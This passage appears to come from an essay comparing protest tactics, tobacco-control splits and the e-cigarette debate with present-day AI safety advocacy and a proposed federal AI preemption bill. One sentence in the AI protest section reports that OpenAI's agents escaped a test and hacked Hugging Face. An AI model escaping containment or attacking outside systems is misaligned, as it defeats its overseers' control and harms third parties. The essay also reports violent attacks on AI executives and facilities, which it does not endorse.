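In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Simpson, tested the idea outside the laboratory. Over four days in November 2022, supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and police stopped the traffic. The study used surveys of 1,415 British adults taken before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organization, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, a net gain of roughly 37 people in the sample. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also felt closer to Friends of the Earth. But a United Nations climate conference opened that week, and people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the protest and the conference. The survey also had no comparison group that missed the protest altogether. The two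 studies aren't fully independent, because Simpson worked on both.

Other studies found that radical protest harms the movements associated with it. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments with about 3,400 people in which tactics such as blocking highways and vandalizing property reduced support for the movement that used them. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were running a survey in Barcelona in 2016 when riots broke out over the eviction of squatters. Support for the 15-M movement, a largely peaceful campaign against austerity that the public associated with the squatters, fell by 12 percentage points. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans.

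Most of these results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, people judged the group that blocked the road, or the movement it belonged to, while in Simpson's experiments they judged a separate, moderate group. Someone stuck in traffic can dislike Just Stop Oil, think better of Friends of the Earth, and feel the same as before about oil. Haines and Wasow studied the same movement in the same years, but Haines found that foundations and federal officials responded to the riots by funding moderates, while Wasow found that some white voters responded by voting for Richard Nixon.

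The findings from Barcelona and Britain still conflict, most likely because people in Britain could tell Friends of the Earth apart from the group that ran the blockade. Friends of the Earth had worked in Britain for half a century and took no part in the blockade. The 15-M movement was a loose network without clear members or leaders, so it could not show that the rioters didn't belong to it. Violence also frightens people more than a traffic jam does. No study has varied both the level of violence and how easily the public can tell the groups apart, so it's hard to say which matters more.

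Members of a radical group can go to prison even when the group helps its movement. In 2024 a judge sentenced five people who had planned the M25 protest to four or five years in prison, but an appeal court later shortened their sentences.

### Disruptive protest against AI

PauseAI settled in advance the kind of question that split the Clamshell Alliance, whose members had agreed to be nonviolent without agreeing whether cutting a fence was violent. A PauseAI member only has to ask whether an action is legal. Stop AI also rejects violence but is willing to break the law, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for one such blockade in August 2026. She is believed to be the first person jailed for direct action against AI, according to a newspaper report republished by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website.

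Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. In autumn 2026, three of its members entered a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was addressing a dinner, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff pushed them out. Another member stood on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. These protests were much milder than the occupation of Seabrook, though one of the hotel protesters had previously glued herself to roads in climate protests.

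In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, had threatened the company. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI also said it had warned the police and the AI companies about him, which would have been a harder step than issuing a statement.

More serious incidents followed in 2026. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone else fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data center. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and wrote "burn the data centers" on a wall. Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, expects more attacks if governments ignore demands for accountability.

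Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organization, calls disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive". He thinks the public will turn against the whole movement and the companies will call its members criminals. The British evidence suggests that he's too pessimistic about stunts like Pull the Plug's if people know the difference between the two organizations, but probably few do. PauseAI is only a few years old and marched beside Pull the Plug in February, so the Barcelona result is more worrying for it than for Friends of the Earth. Condemning violence quickly and having a public ban on illegal acts, which reporters can look up, both help people see the difference.

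PauseAI may also be the wrong group to expect to benefit from more radical activists. Simpson's participants viewed the moderate group more favorably because it seemed less extreme than the other, but a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development is a radical demand even when made politely. Groups that ask for safety tests or incident reports could gain more from the contrast.

Any effect of radical groups would have been hard to detect in 2026. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents escaped a test that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Anyone comparing surveys from before and after a Pull the Plug protest that week would have attributed the effect of Coxon's resignation to the protesters.

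## Tobacco control's splits over deals with the industry

American tobacco campaigners split in 1997 over whether to bargain with an industry they had fought for decades, and again over a law that Congress passed in 2009. People who want AI regulated are now having a similar argument about a bill in the House of Representatives. The Clamshell Alliance split over a different question, how far its members should go to obstruct a company.

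### The offer of June 1997

By the spring of 1997, some 40 state attorneys general were suing the cigarette companies to recover what their states had spent on treating sick smokers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also claimed the right to regulate cigarettes as devices that deliver a drug, nicotine. In April a federal judge ruled that the agency could restrict sales to minors but not advertising. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, credited the FDA's rule and this ruling with pushing the companies to negotiate. A Nebraska senator said in a speech in the Congressional Record (1998) that the companies were afraid of juries. The companies offered to accept FDA regulation but insisted on protection from lawsuits, which supports the senator's view.

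On June 20 the negotiators published a proposal for Congress to turn into law, reproduced in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997). The companies would pay about $368 billion over 25 years, including $500 million a year for a national campaign against smoking. They would give up billboards and stop using cartoons and people in advertisements, including Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man. They would release their internal research on health, let the FDA regulate nicotine and other ingredients, and pay surcharges if underage smoking did not fall sharply. States and cities could still pass stricter laws on smoking in public places.

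Smokers would have paid most of the money. Payments of $368 billion over 25 years average $14.7 billion a year, and Americans were buying about 24 billion packs a year, so the companies could recover the cost by raising the price about 61 cents a pack. The Tax Foundation estimated 62 cents. Health groups liked the higher price because it would make some people quit, but it would have done little to punish shareholders.

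In return, the companies wanted Congress to bar class actions, suits over nicotine addiction, and punitive damages for past conduct, and to cap their annual payouts in individual suits. A smoker with lung cancer could still sue for medical costs and lost wages. But few lawyers would spend years fighting a cigarette company for one client's medical bills. Class actions, which combine thousands of claims, and punitive damages, which can multiply an award many times, made the cases worth bringing.

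According to a U.S. Senate report on the bill that followed, Congress could not impose the whole package unless the companies consented to some of the terms, because the Constitution would otherwise have protected them. The advertising limits were the main problem, since the First Amendment covers truthful advertising for legal products. People who wanted those limits quickly therefore had a reason to offer the companies something in return.

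### Myers and his opponents

Matthew Myers, the chief lawyer of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, represented public health in the talks. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), the negotiators chose him as an honest broker. Myers hesitated, then joined because he thought the companies might never offer so much again. No health group had voted to send him, and he told few of his allies what was going on, which made them suspicious.

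Stanton Glantz, the nonsmokers' rights activist, led the opposition to the proposed settlement. In CorpWatch's interview *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he said that whistleblowers and leaked documents had put the industry "on the ropes." He wanted lawsuits to bankrupt it, and preferred to seek new laws in cities and states because he expected the companies' lobbyists to win in Washington. Less influential campaigners had other objections. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Health Activists Blast Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, an official of the American Lung Association of San Francisco complained that the deal ignored smokers abroad, who by then bought more of the companies' cigarettes than Americans did.

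C. Everett Koop, the former Surgeon General, and David Kessler, who had just left the FDA, were willing to work with Congress but thought the deal's terms were too weak. Public health experts told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that teenagers would stop smoking only if the price rose by $1.50 or more at once and the FDA had full control over tobacco. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of corporations, argued that the deal would weaken powers the FDA already had.

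These differences led to two coalitions. Myers's group joined the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and others in ENACT (Effective National Action to Control Tobacco), which would consider limits on lawsuits if the rest of the bill was strong enough. The American Lung Association, Public Citizen and many grassroots groups formed Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which rejected any limit. A chart that two of its members helped prepare, now in the files of President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council, repeatedly lists their position on legal protections as "No Special Relief". Another group picketed the Campaign's office with "wanted" posters of Myers and falsely claimed that the Campaign expected to make millions from the deal.

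Save Lives, Not Tobacco had a point about Myers's authority to negotiate. He could fairly say what health groups wanted from the companies, but the right to sue belonged to smokers and their families, who had not asked him to negotiate for them. Norma Broin and other flight attendants had been suing since 1991, and the 1997 proposal would have ended class actions like theirs. The companies settled with them that October for $300 million, which paid for medical research.

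### The McCain bill

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, wrote the main bill to carry out the deal. It would have raised the companies' payments by 40 percent, to $516 billion, roughly doubled the penalties for missing youth smoking targets, and given the FDA more power. It would also have removed much of the companies' legal protection, leaving a yearly cap on damages. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998.

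The tobacco companies then spent about $40 million on advertisements that called the bill a tax on working people. Senators kept adding provisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the version they debated would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by about $1.10 over five years and used some of the money for tax cuts and drug enforcement. On June 17, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed, and the Senate sent the bill back to committee.

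Pertschuk, a former Federal Trade Commission chairman who knew Myers well, concludes in *Smoke in Their Eyes* that the movement's own leaders struck the "killing blows", according to Publishers Weekly. A united movement might have closed the three-vote gap. But the companies withdrew because the price had gone up and the protection had shrunk, and Koop, Kessler and much of ENACT had also wanted a stronger bill. Glantz's attacks on Myers made the campaign unpleasant but were not the main reason it failed.

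### What the states got instead

In November 1998, 46 states settled their own lawsuits for $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had already settled. The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and using cartoon characters, but they could still use the Marlboro Man. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation, which ran a national campaign against smoking with about $300 million a year at first. The states could not give the FDA any authority, and their citizens kept the right to sue.

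*Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004), in the Journal of the National Cancer Institute, recounts what happened to the rest of the money. The leaders of the National Governors Association promised to spend "a significant portion" on smoking programs, health care, education and children. The settlement put almost no restrictions on how the states spent the money, and a governor could have spent everything on schools and still kept the promise. Congressional auditors found that from 2000 to 2005 the states put about 30 percent of the payments toward health care, 23 percent toward budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent toward tobacco control. They had received about $53 billion, so tobacco control got roughly $300 million a year across all 46 states.

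The settlement also gave the states a reason to keep the companies in business. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10 billion over its "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. Dozens of states, most of which had been suing the company five years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond because they feared Philip Morris would miss its next payment to them.

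### The 2009 law

The Supreme Court ended the FDA's own attempt to regulate cigarettes in March 2000, by a vote of five to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2008), the Court reasoned that the FDA may only approve products that are safe and effective, so if it had authority over cigarettes it would have to ban them, which Congress had plainly never wanted. The power that Multinational Monitor wanted to protect in 1997 had lasted less than four years, and only Congress could restore it.

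The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and Philip Morris both supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The bill came out of months of negotiation, first reached Congress in 2004, and passed in June 2009. It let the FDA set standards for cigarettes, reduce nicotine (though not to zero), and enforce its 1996 limits on marketing to children. It also required large picture warnings and let states restrict cigarette advertising again. The law left smokers' right to sue intact, so health groups obtained FDA authority without accepting the limits on lawsuits that the companies had demanded in 1997.

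In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) opposed the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. They argued that Philip Morris, as the market leader, would benefit from any rules that preserved the existing market, and that "FDA regulated" would make its cigarettes sound safer. They also objected to the nonvoting tobacco representatives on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Their best example of the law's dangers was fire safety, where states had required cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them while the industry blocked a federal rule. The law still allows state fire rules but forbids states to set other standards for what goes into a cigarette.

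The law banned flavors such as strawberry and chocolate but exempted menthol, which makes smoke less harsh. *Assessment of Menthol and Nonmenthol Cigarette Consumption in the US* (Delnevo, Giovenco and Villanti, 2020) reports that 86.5 percent of Black smokers used menthol cigarettes. Seven former federal health secretaries protested the exemption in 2008, and the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support for the bill. Congress told the FDA to study menthol. *The proposed rule of the FDA banning menthol as a characterizing flavor* (Romeo-Stuppy, 2022) reports that 19 health organizations petitioned for a ban in 2013, and that some campaigners sued in 2020 because the agency had never answered. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

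Supporters of the law could reply that without it the FDA would have had no power to propose a ban. Glantz and his colleagues answered that the terms dated from a time when Republicans controlled Congress, and that advocates did not ask for more after Barack Obama won in 2008. The Senate's 79 to 17 vote for the bill suggests that they could have. Some of those senators would probably have dropped their support if Philip Morris had turned against the bill, but its supporters had 19 more votes than they needed to end debate.

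### Whether holding out paid

Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the 1997 proposal with what campaigners had won over the next six years. They found that, apart from FDA regulation, the movement had achieved many of the proposal's policies and gone beyond several. Glantz was defending his own judgment, but much of the record supports him. Cigarette prices and taxes rose, and hundreds of cities banned smoking in restaurants and bars.

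Keeping the right to sue also proved valuable. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded a class of smokers $145 billion in punitive damages. Higher courts threw out the award but let the smokers sue individually and rely on the jury's findings, and thousands did. The Justice Department had also sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had violated the racketeering law.

The main harm from holding out was that FDA regulation came 11 years later than it would have under the McCain bill. If a weak law in 1998 would have prevented 100 deaths a year and a stronger one in 2009 prevented 150, the stronger law would not have caught up in total deaths prevented until 2031. This example understates the harm of holding out if Congress could have strengthened the weak law in the meantime, and overstates it if the weak law would have blocked later improvements.

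Campaigners can find precedents both for and against compromise. Washington Monthly cites the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which Lyndon Johnson weakened to get it passed, expecting stronger laws to follow, as they did in 1964 and 1965. Glantz and his colleagues cite the cigarette labeling law of 1965, which put a warning on every pack but barred states from regulating cigarette advertising. Most of that bar lasted until 2009. Both laws gave liberals less than they wanted, but the civil rights law left them free to seek stronger measures.

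### AI companies on both sides

In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI lobbied against it. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to toughen a state law it once fought. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund super PACs that want a national law to override state rules. Stan argues that OpenAI wants to help write the rules, whichever government adopts them. Philip Morris's support for FDA regulation fits the same explanation.

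The closest tobacco campaigners came to having an ally like Anthropic was Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers. Liggett was nearly broke and needed settlements, so in 1996 and 1997 it split from the other companies, settled with the states and handed over internal documents. Anthropic is one of the richest AI companies and a large donor to the campaign for regulation, so its allies have more to gain from it and more reason to worry about what it wants.

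Six companies, including both of these, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as self-policing. The accord is not legally enforceable, but nobody gave up any rights to get it.

Guardrails Action, a progressive group, sent candidates a letter that autumn threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to anyone who did not commit to AI safety rules, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Any group can make that kind of threat on its own authority. Myers got into trouble because he offered concessions on behalf of others, and AI groups will face the same difficulty once they start discussing what to accept in exchange for a federal law.

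### The preemption clause

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that openly set out such an exchange. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, admit licensed auditors every six months, and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. For three years, states could regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it. The 2009 tobacco law divided power in much the same way, putting the product under federal control and leaving the sale and use of cigarettes mostly to states.

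MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the AFL-CIO opposed the draft, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI safety rules. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Republicans, also opposed it. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had already seen his own bill requiring safety plans and incident reports fail. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate's Republican leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado also replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original. States can therefore retreat without any preemption law, which weakens the argument for leaving AI safety to them.

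Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills in July and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would give these developers much less protection than the cigarette companies had asked for. It would stop states from placing new duties on them in the areas the bill regulates, which are risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Generally applicable law would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If courts read that exception broadly, people harmed by AI could still sue, and the public nuisance case that Irreplaceable's education fund and its partners filed in November could continue.

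Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She is doing what Glantz and his colleagues wished the tobacco-control groups had done in 2009, after an election improved the groups' position. But Obama was ready to sign a tobacco law, whereas Trump is president until January 2029 and his officials have spent a year fighting state AI laws.

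Trahan's change also takes away most of what the industry would get. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states. Under a federal floor, companies would still have to check the law in California and New York. The 1998 senators improved their bill in the same way until the tobacco companies withdrew. Democrats will have 56 senators and 259 representatives. That leaves them four senators short of ending debate, and 11 senators and 31 representatives short of overriding a veto, so they would probably need some Republicans who listen to the industry.

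Industry and safety groups may both accept a bill that contains only audits and disclosure, without preemption. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates support these measures (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Most of the 1997 advertising limits needed the tobacco companies' consent, but Congress can probably require an audit without AI companies' consent. AI companies want a federal law mainly because there are so many state laws. Schruers's trade group counted 131 that passed in 2025 (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Preemption would remove that pressure, so campaigners who accept it early will have less to bargain with later.

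Advocates may have to wait anyway. At a panel in Washington on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads a privacy group, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia also objected to the three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His remark gives people who expect superintelligence soon a reason to accept a weaker law than Glantz would have, since a delay like the FDA's 11 years would be far too long for them. It also gives them a reason to object to a freeze on state laws, which would cover the years they think matter most.

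Under the June draft, the audit rules and the freeze would have expired together after three years unless Congress renewed them. The cigarette labeling law's limits on state advertising rules were also due to expire, in July 1969, but Congress replaced them with a broader ban that had no expiry date.

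## The e-cigarette dispute within tobacco control

Shops began selling e-cigarettes while American campaigners were fighting over the 2009 tobacco law, and neither side had planned for them. An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapor that the user inhales. It burns no tobacco, and the smoke from burning tobacco causes most tobacco deaths. Nearly everyone in tobacco control accepts that a smoker who switches completely is better off. But they have argued bitterly for more than a decade about whether governments should encourage smokers to switch, because e-cigarettes also appeal to teenagers.

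Encouraging the switch is a form of harm reduction, which means making a dangerous practice less harmful instead of trying to end it. The British psychiatrist Michael Russell made the basic argument in 1976, when he wrote that people smoke for the nicotine but die from the tar.

### Adult smokers and teenagers

Fifteen past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main research society, argued in *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes* (Balfour, Benowitz and colleagues, 2021) that American health groups had thought almost entirely about children and too little about adult smokers. One of the fifteen, Kenneth Warner of the University of Michigan, explained why in an interview, *Current focus on preventing youth vaping could hinder adults' efforts* (Baeza Bickel, 2021). He said educated people rarely met a smoker at work or at dinner,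 so they assumed the problem was nearly over. But smoking kills 480,000 Americans a year, and one adult in seven still smoked, with the highest rates among people who were poor or mentally ill.

Most smokers also believed, wrongly, that vaping was at least as dangerous as smoking. Warner partly blamed the press, since 70 percent of American news coverage of vaping mentioned the risks to children and only 37 percent mentioned the possible benefit to adults. An outbreak of lung injuries that killed 68 Americans in 2019 and early 2020 must have scared some smokers off vaping too, though investigators traced most of it to an additive in illegal cannabis cartridges.

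The strongest evidence for concern about teenagers comes from 2019, when 20 percent of American middle and high school students were using e-cigarettes, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. Many had never smoked. The most popular brand, Juul, sold pods with about 59 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter, in flavors that had included mango. In December 2018 Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul. Cigarette companies had spent decades selling "light" cigarettes to people who might otherwise have quit, and smokers made up for the lower tar by inhaling harder. Campaigners who remembered this did not want to consider another safer product from the same owners. Critics of the past presidents' article also argued that teenagers have little political voice and never agreed to take part in a national experiment.

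Both sides cite the finding that young nonsmokers who vape are about three times as likely as others to start smoking. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* cites one review that reports this figure and another that could not tell whether vaping was the cause. Warner thinks much of the link arises because teenagers who take risks try both products. National figures support his view. Smoking among American high school students fell from 5.8 percent in 2019 to 1.8 percent in 2025, so vaping can have led at most 1.8 percent of the students now in high school to smoke, though more could start as adults.

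Youth vaping has fallen too. In the FDA's latest *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, 5.2 percent of students had used e-cigarettes in the past 30 days and 1.4 percent had smoked cigarettes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026) notes that this leaves 1.4 million young users, more than 40 percent of whom vape frequently, and that the number did not fall significantly after 2024. About nine in ten used flavors, so the Campaign objects to the FDA's recent approval of fruit-flavored products. Warner's group would still allow flavors, but only in adult-only shops, because adults trying to quit smoking like them too.

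### Whether e-cigarettes help people quit

In 2019 Peter Hajek and colleagues reported a trial of 886 smokers at English stop-smoking services. Half received an e-cigarette and half nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, and everyone had counseling. After a year, 18.0 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the nicotine replacement group.

Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults. It estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement. The reviewers are confident of that difference, but less sure how e-cigarettes compare with no help, because people in those trials knew which treatment they were getting.

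Smokers outside trials do less well. An American study, *Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking*, followed 2,443 daily smokers who had tried to quit. About 10 percent had stopped for at least a year, whether they had used e-cigarettes, medicines or no aid. Smokers who choose an aid may be more addicted, which would hide its benefit, but they also don't get the counseling that trials provide. According to a Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids fact sheet, the US Preventive Services Task Force cited gaps in the evidence in 2021 and told doctors to recommend other treatments. By July 2026, a panel of 24 experts convened by the research society wanted American clinicians to discuss e-cigarettes with patients, according to University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Benefits of Smoking Cessation Far Outweigh Risks of E-Cigarettes*.

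Small differences in such assumptions can reverse an estimate of the total effect. One American model, described and criticized in *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products*, estimated that e-cigarettes would help only 2,070 extra adults quit for good but turn 168,000 young people into smokers. At Cochrane's rates, the 3.5 million adults in that model would include 70,000 to 140,000 extra quitters after six months. Even if nine in ten of them went back to cigarettes, at least 7,000 would still have quit. The figure of 168,000 assumes that vaping itself causes teenagers to smoke, which is disputed.

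### The 95 percent estimate

In 2015 Public Health England, then a government agency, said that e-cigarettes were around 95 percent less harmful than cigarettes. The figure came from a 2014 exercise in which David Nutt and eleven other experts scored 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm, then weighted the scores by importance. Cigarettes scored 99.6 out of 100 and e-cigarettes scored 4. The panel acknowledged that it had little hard evidence on most of the harms. The Lancet called the panel's work an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for official advice and noted that one panelist had advised an e-cigarette distributor.

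The number gives a false impression of precision, but later measurements support part of the claim. In 2017 Lion Shahab and colleagues found that long-term vapers who had quit smoking had 97 percent less of a by-product of one tobacco carcinogen in their urine than smokers did. This is good evidence about some cancers, but much weaker evidence about damage to the heart and lungs. Lung cancer often takes forty years to appear, and nobody has vaped for that long.

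### Opposite policies

Britain judged e-cigarettes by comparing them with cigarettes. Its rules cap nicotine at 20 milligrams per milliliter, a third of the strength of Juul's American pods. In 2023 the government promised vaping kits to as many as a million English smokers. When teenagers took up cheap disposable devices, ministers banned those from June 2025 but left refillable ones on sale.

Australia treated e-cigarettes as medicines and required a prescription for nicotine vapes from 2021. When most users ignored the rule, it restricted all vape sales to pharmacies in 2024. The World Health Organization asked governments in December 2023 to ban flavors and regulate e-cigarettes much as they regulate cigarettes. It said e-cigarettes sold as consumer products had not been shown to help people quit across a whole population. That claim is compatible with Hajek's result, since a product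 can work in a clinic without changing national smoking rates.

New Zealand made it easy for adults to buy vapes, so it is a fair place to look for a national effect on smoking. Daily smoking among New Zealand adults fell from about 12 percent in 2019/20 to 7 percent in 2023/24. But Australia's rate also fell, from 11 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2022–23. New Zealand's faster decline is encouraging, though the two countries' surveys differ and both had been raising cigarette taxes.

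Health organizations also disagreed about what local data showed. When New Zealand consulted on its vaping rules, 18 of them relied on the same few sources about young people, according to *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*. Four agreed with the industry that vaping was reducing youth smoking or that few young people vaped. The other 14 argued that too many young people vaped or that youth smoking was rising.

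### Fewer deaths, no nicotine or a defeated industry

People who agreed on every number above could still disagree about policy because they have different aims. Hajek's trial is an example. Of the 79 people in the e-cigarette group who had stopped smoking after a year, 63 were still vaping, while only 4 of the 44 who had quit in the nicotine-replacement group were still using nicotine replacement. E-cigarettes nearly doubled the rate of quitting smoking, which favors them if the aim is to prevent deaths from smoking. They did worse than patches and gum if the aim is to end nicotine use, since about 4 percent of the e-cigarette group gave up both cigarettes and e-cigarettes, compared with 9 percent of the other group who gave up both cigarettes and nicotine replacement.

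Campaigners whose main aim is to defeat the tobacco companies would want to know who made the e-cigarette, which they can't learn from the trial. They have a reason to care, because a company that profits from addiction will probably look for new addicts when smokers die or quit. But their position can lead them to oppose a product that would save lives if someone else sold it.

Before e-cigarettes, tobacco-control campaigners rarely had to choose between preventing deaths, reducing nicotine use and hurting the tobacco companies. A higher cigarette tax, for example, did all three.

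### Damage to the field

Smith, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates*, interviewed 26 people involved in Scottish vaping policy. One researcher complained of "public health fighting amongst itself", and others described insults and broken friendships. Yet most interviewees placed themselves somewhere in the middle of the debate. One health organization had relaxed its position after years of British data showed little sign that vaping led young people to smoke.

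The groups also agreed on more than they realized. Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019), in *E-Cigarettes*, found that 84 of 90 health organizations supported a ban on sales to anyone under 18, and 76 supported limits on advertising. They split over vaping in public places, with 54 in favor of a ban and 11 opposed. Interviewees recalled no joint statement even on the points they agreed on, and one said that work on taxes and services for smokers had suffered. From 1994 to 2006 Philip Morris ran a plan called Project Sunrise to exploit differences among its opponents, but e-cigarettes seem to have divided them more.

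Accusations about money made compromise harder. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its president, Derek Yach, had helped to create the WHO's tobacco treaty. The WHO refused to work with the foundation and told governments to do the same, which was reasonable because a cigarette company was paying for the research. Opponents then treated support for vaping as a sign of industry funding, even among scientists who had never taken any. Vaping advocates make the reverse accusation about Michael Bloomberg, who pledged $160 million in 2019 to fight youth vaping. His money rewards groups for focusing on teenagers, though it creates no profit motive.

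The dispute reached the treaty's conference in Geneva in November 2025. The agenda described harm reduction as a tobacco industry narrative, although the treaty lists it as a tobacco control strategy. Campaign groups gave their mocking "Dirty Ashtray" award to New Zealand, whose government defends vaping as a way to quit smoking. The governments did not agree on common rules for the new products.

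### Working for a safer AI company

People who worry about AI face a similar choice when a company promises to build frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, more carefully than its rivals. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues for such a company because some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them, and because a company at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

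In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are closer to the campaigners who want no nicotine use at all. They think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so one built by a careful company would be just as deadly. Other advocates of a pause object to how working at an AI company affects people. Employees depend on the company for pay and access, so they may come to share its assumptions. Pull the Plug objects to corporate power, which a more careful company would still have.

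The comparison fails at an important point, because a smoker who switches to e-cigarettes doesn't make anyone else's cigarettes more dangerous, but a new AI company can make its rivals hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company builds the first superintelligence and 10 percent if a careful one does. A careful company with a 40 percent chance of getting there first would lower the overall risk from 20 to 16 percent. If the extra competition made everyone cut corners and raised both risks by a quarter, the overall risk would be 20 percent again. Anyone deciding whether to work at Anthropic therefore needs an opinion about how much it speeds up the others.

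The evidence is also much worse, because Hajek could assign smokers to one product or the other, but nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic. The company says it had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. So Anthropic joined the race to sell chatbots but didn't start it, and the critics mostly object to what it has done since.

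Both camps can still ask for the same rules, as Scotland's health groups could have done about sales to children. In a September 2026 paper on automated AI research, people at OpenAI and Anthropic joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in calling for auditors inside the companies. Someone who would never work at either company could support that too.

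## Earth Day and the environmental laws of the 1970s

Some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970, but they had no common demand. Congress still passed the country's main laws on air, water and endangered species within four years, by majorities that no environmental bill could get now. By contrast, most of the health organizations that quarreled over vaping wanted the same ban on sales to children, but few of them asked for it together.

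### Organizers who chose their own events

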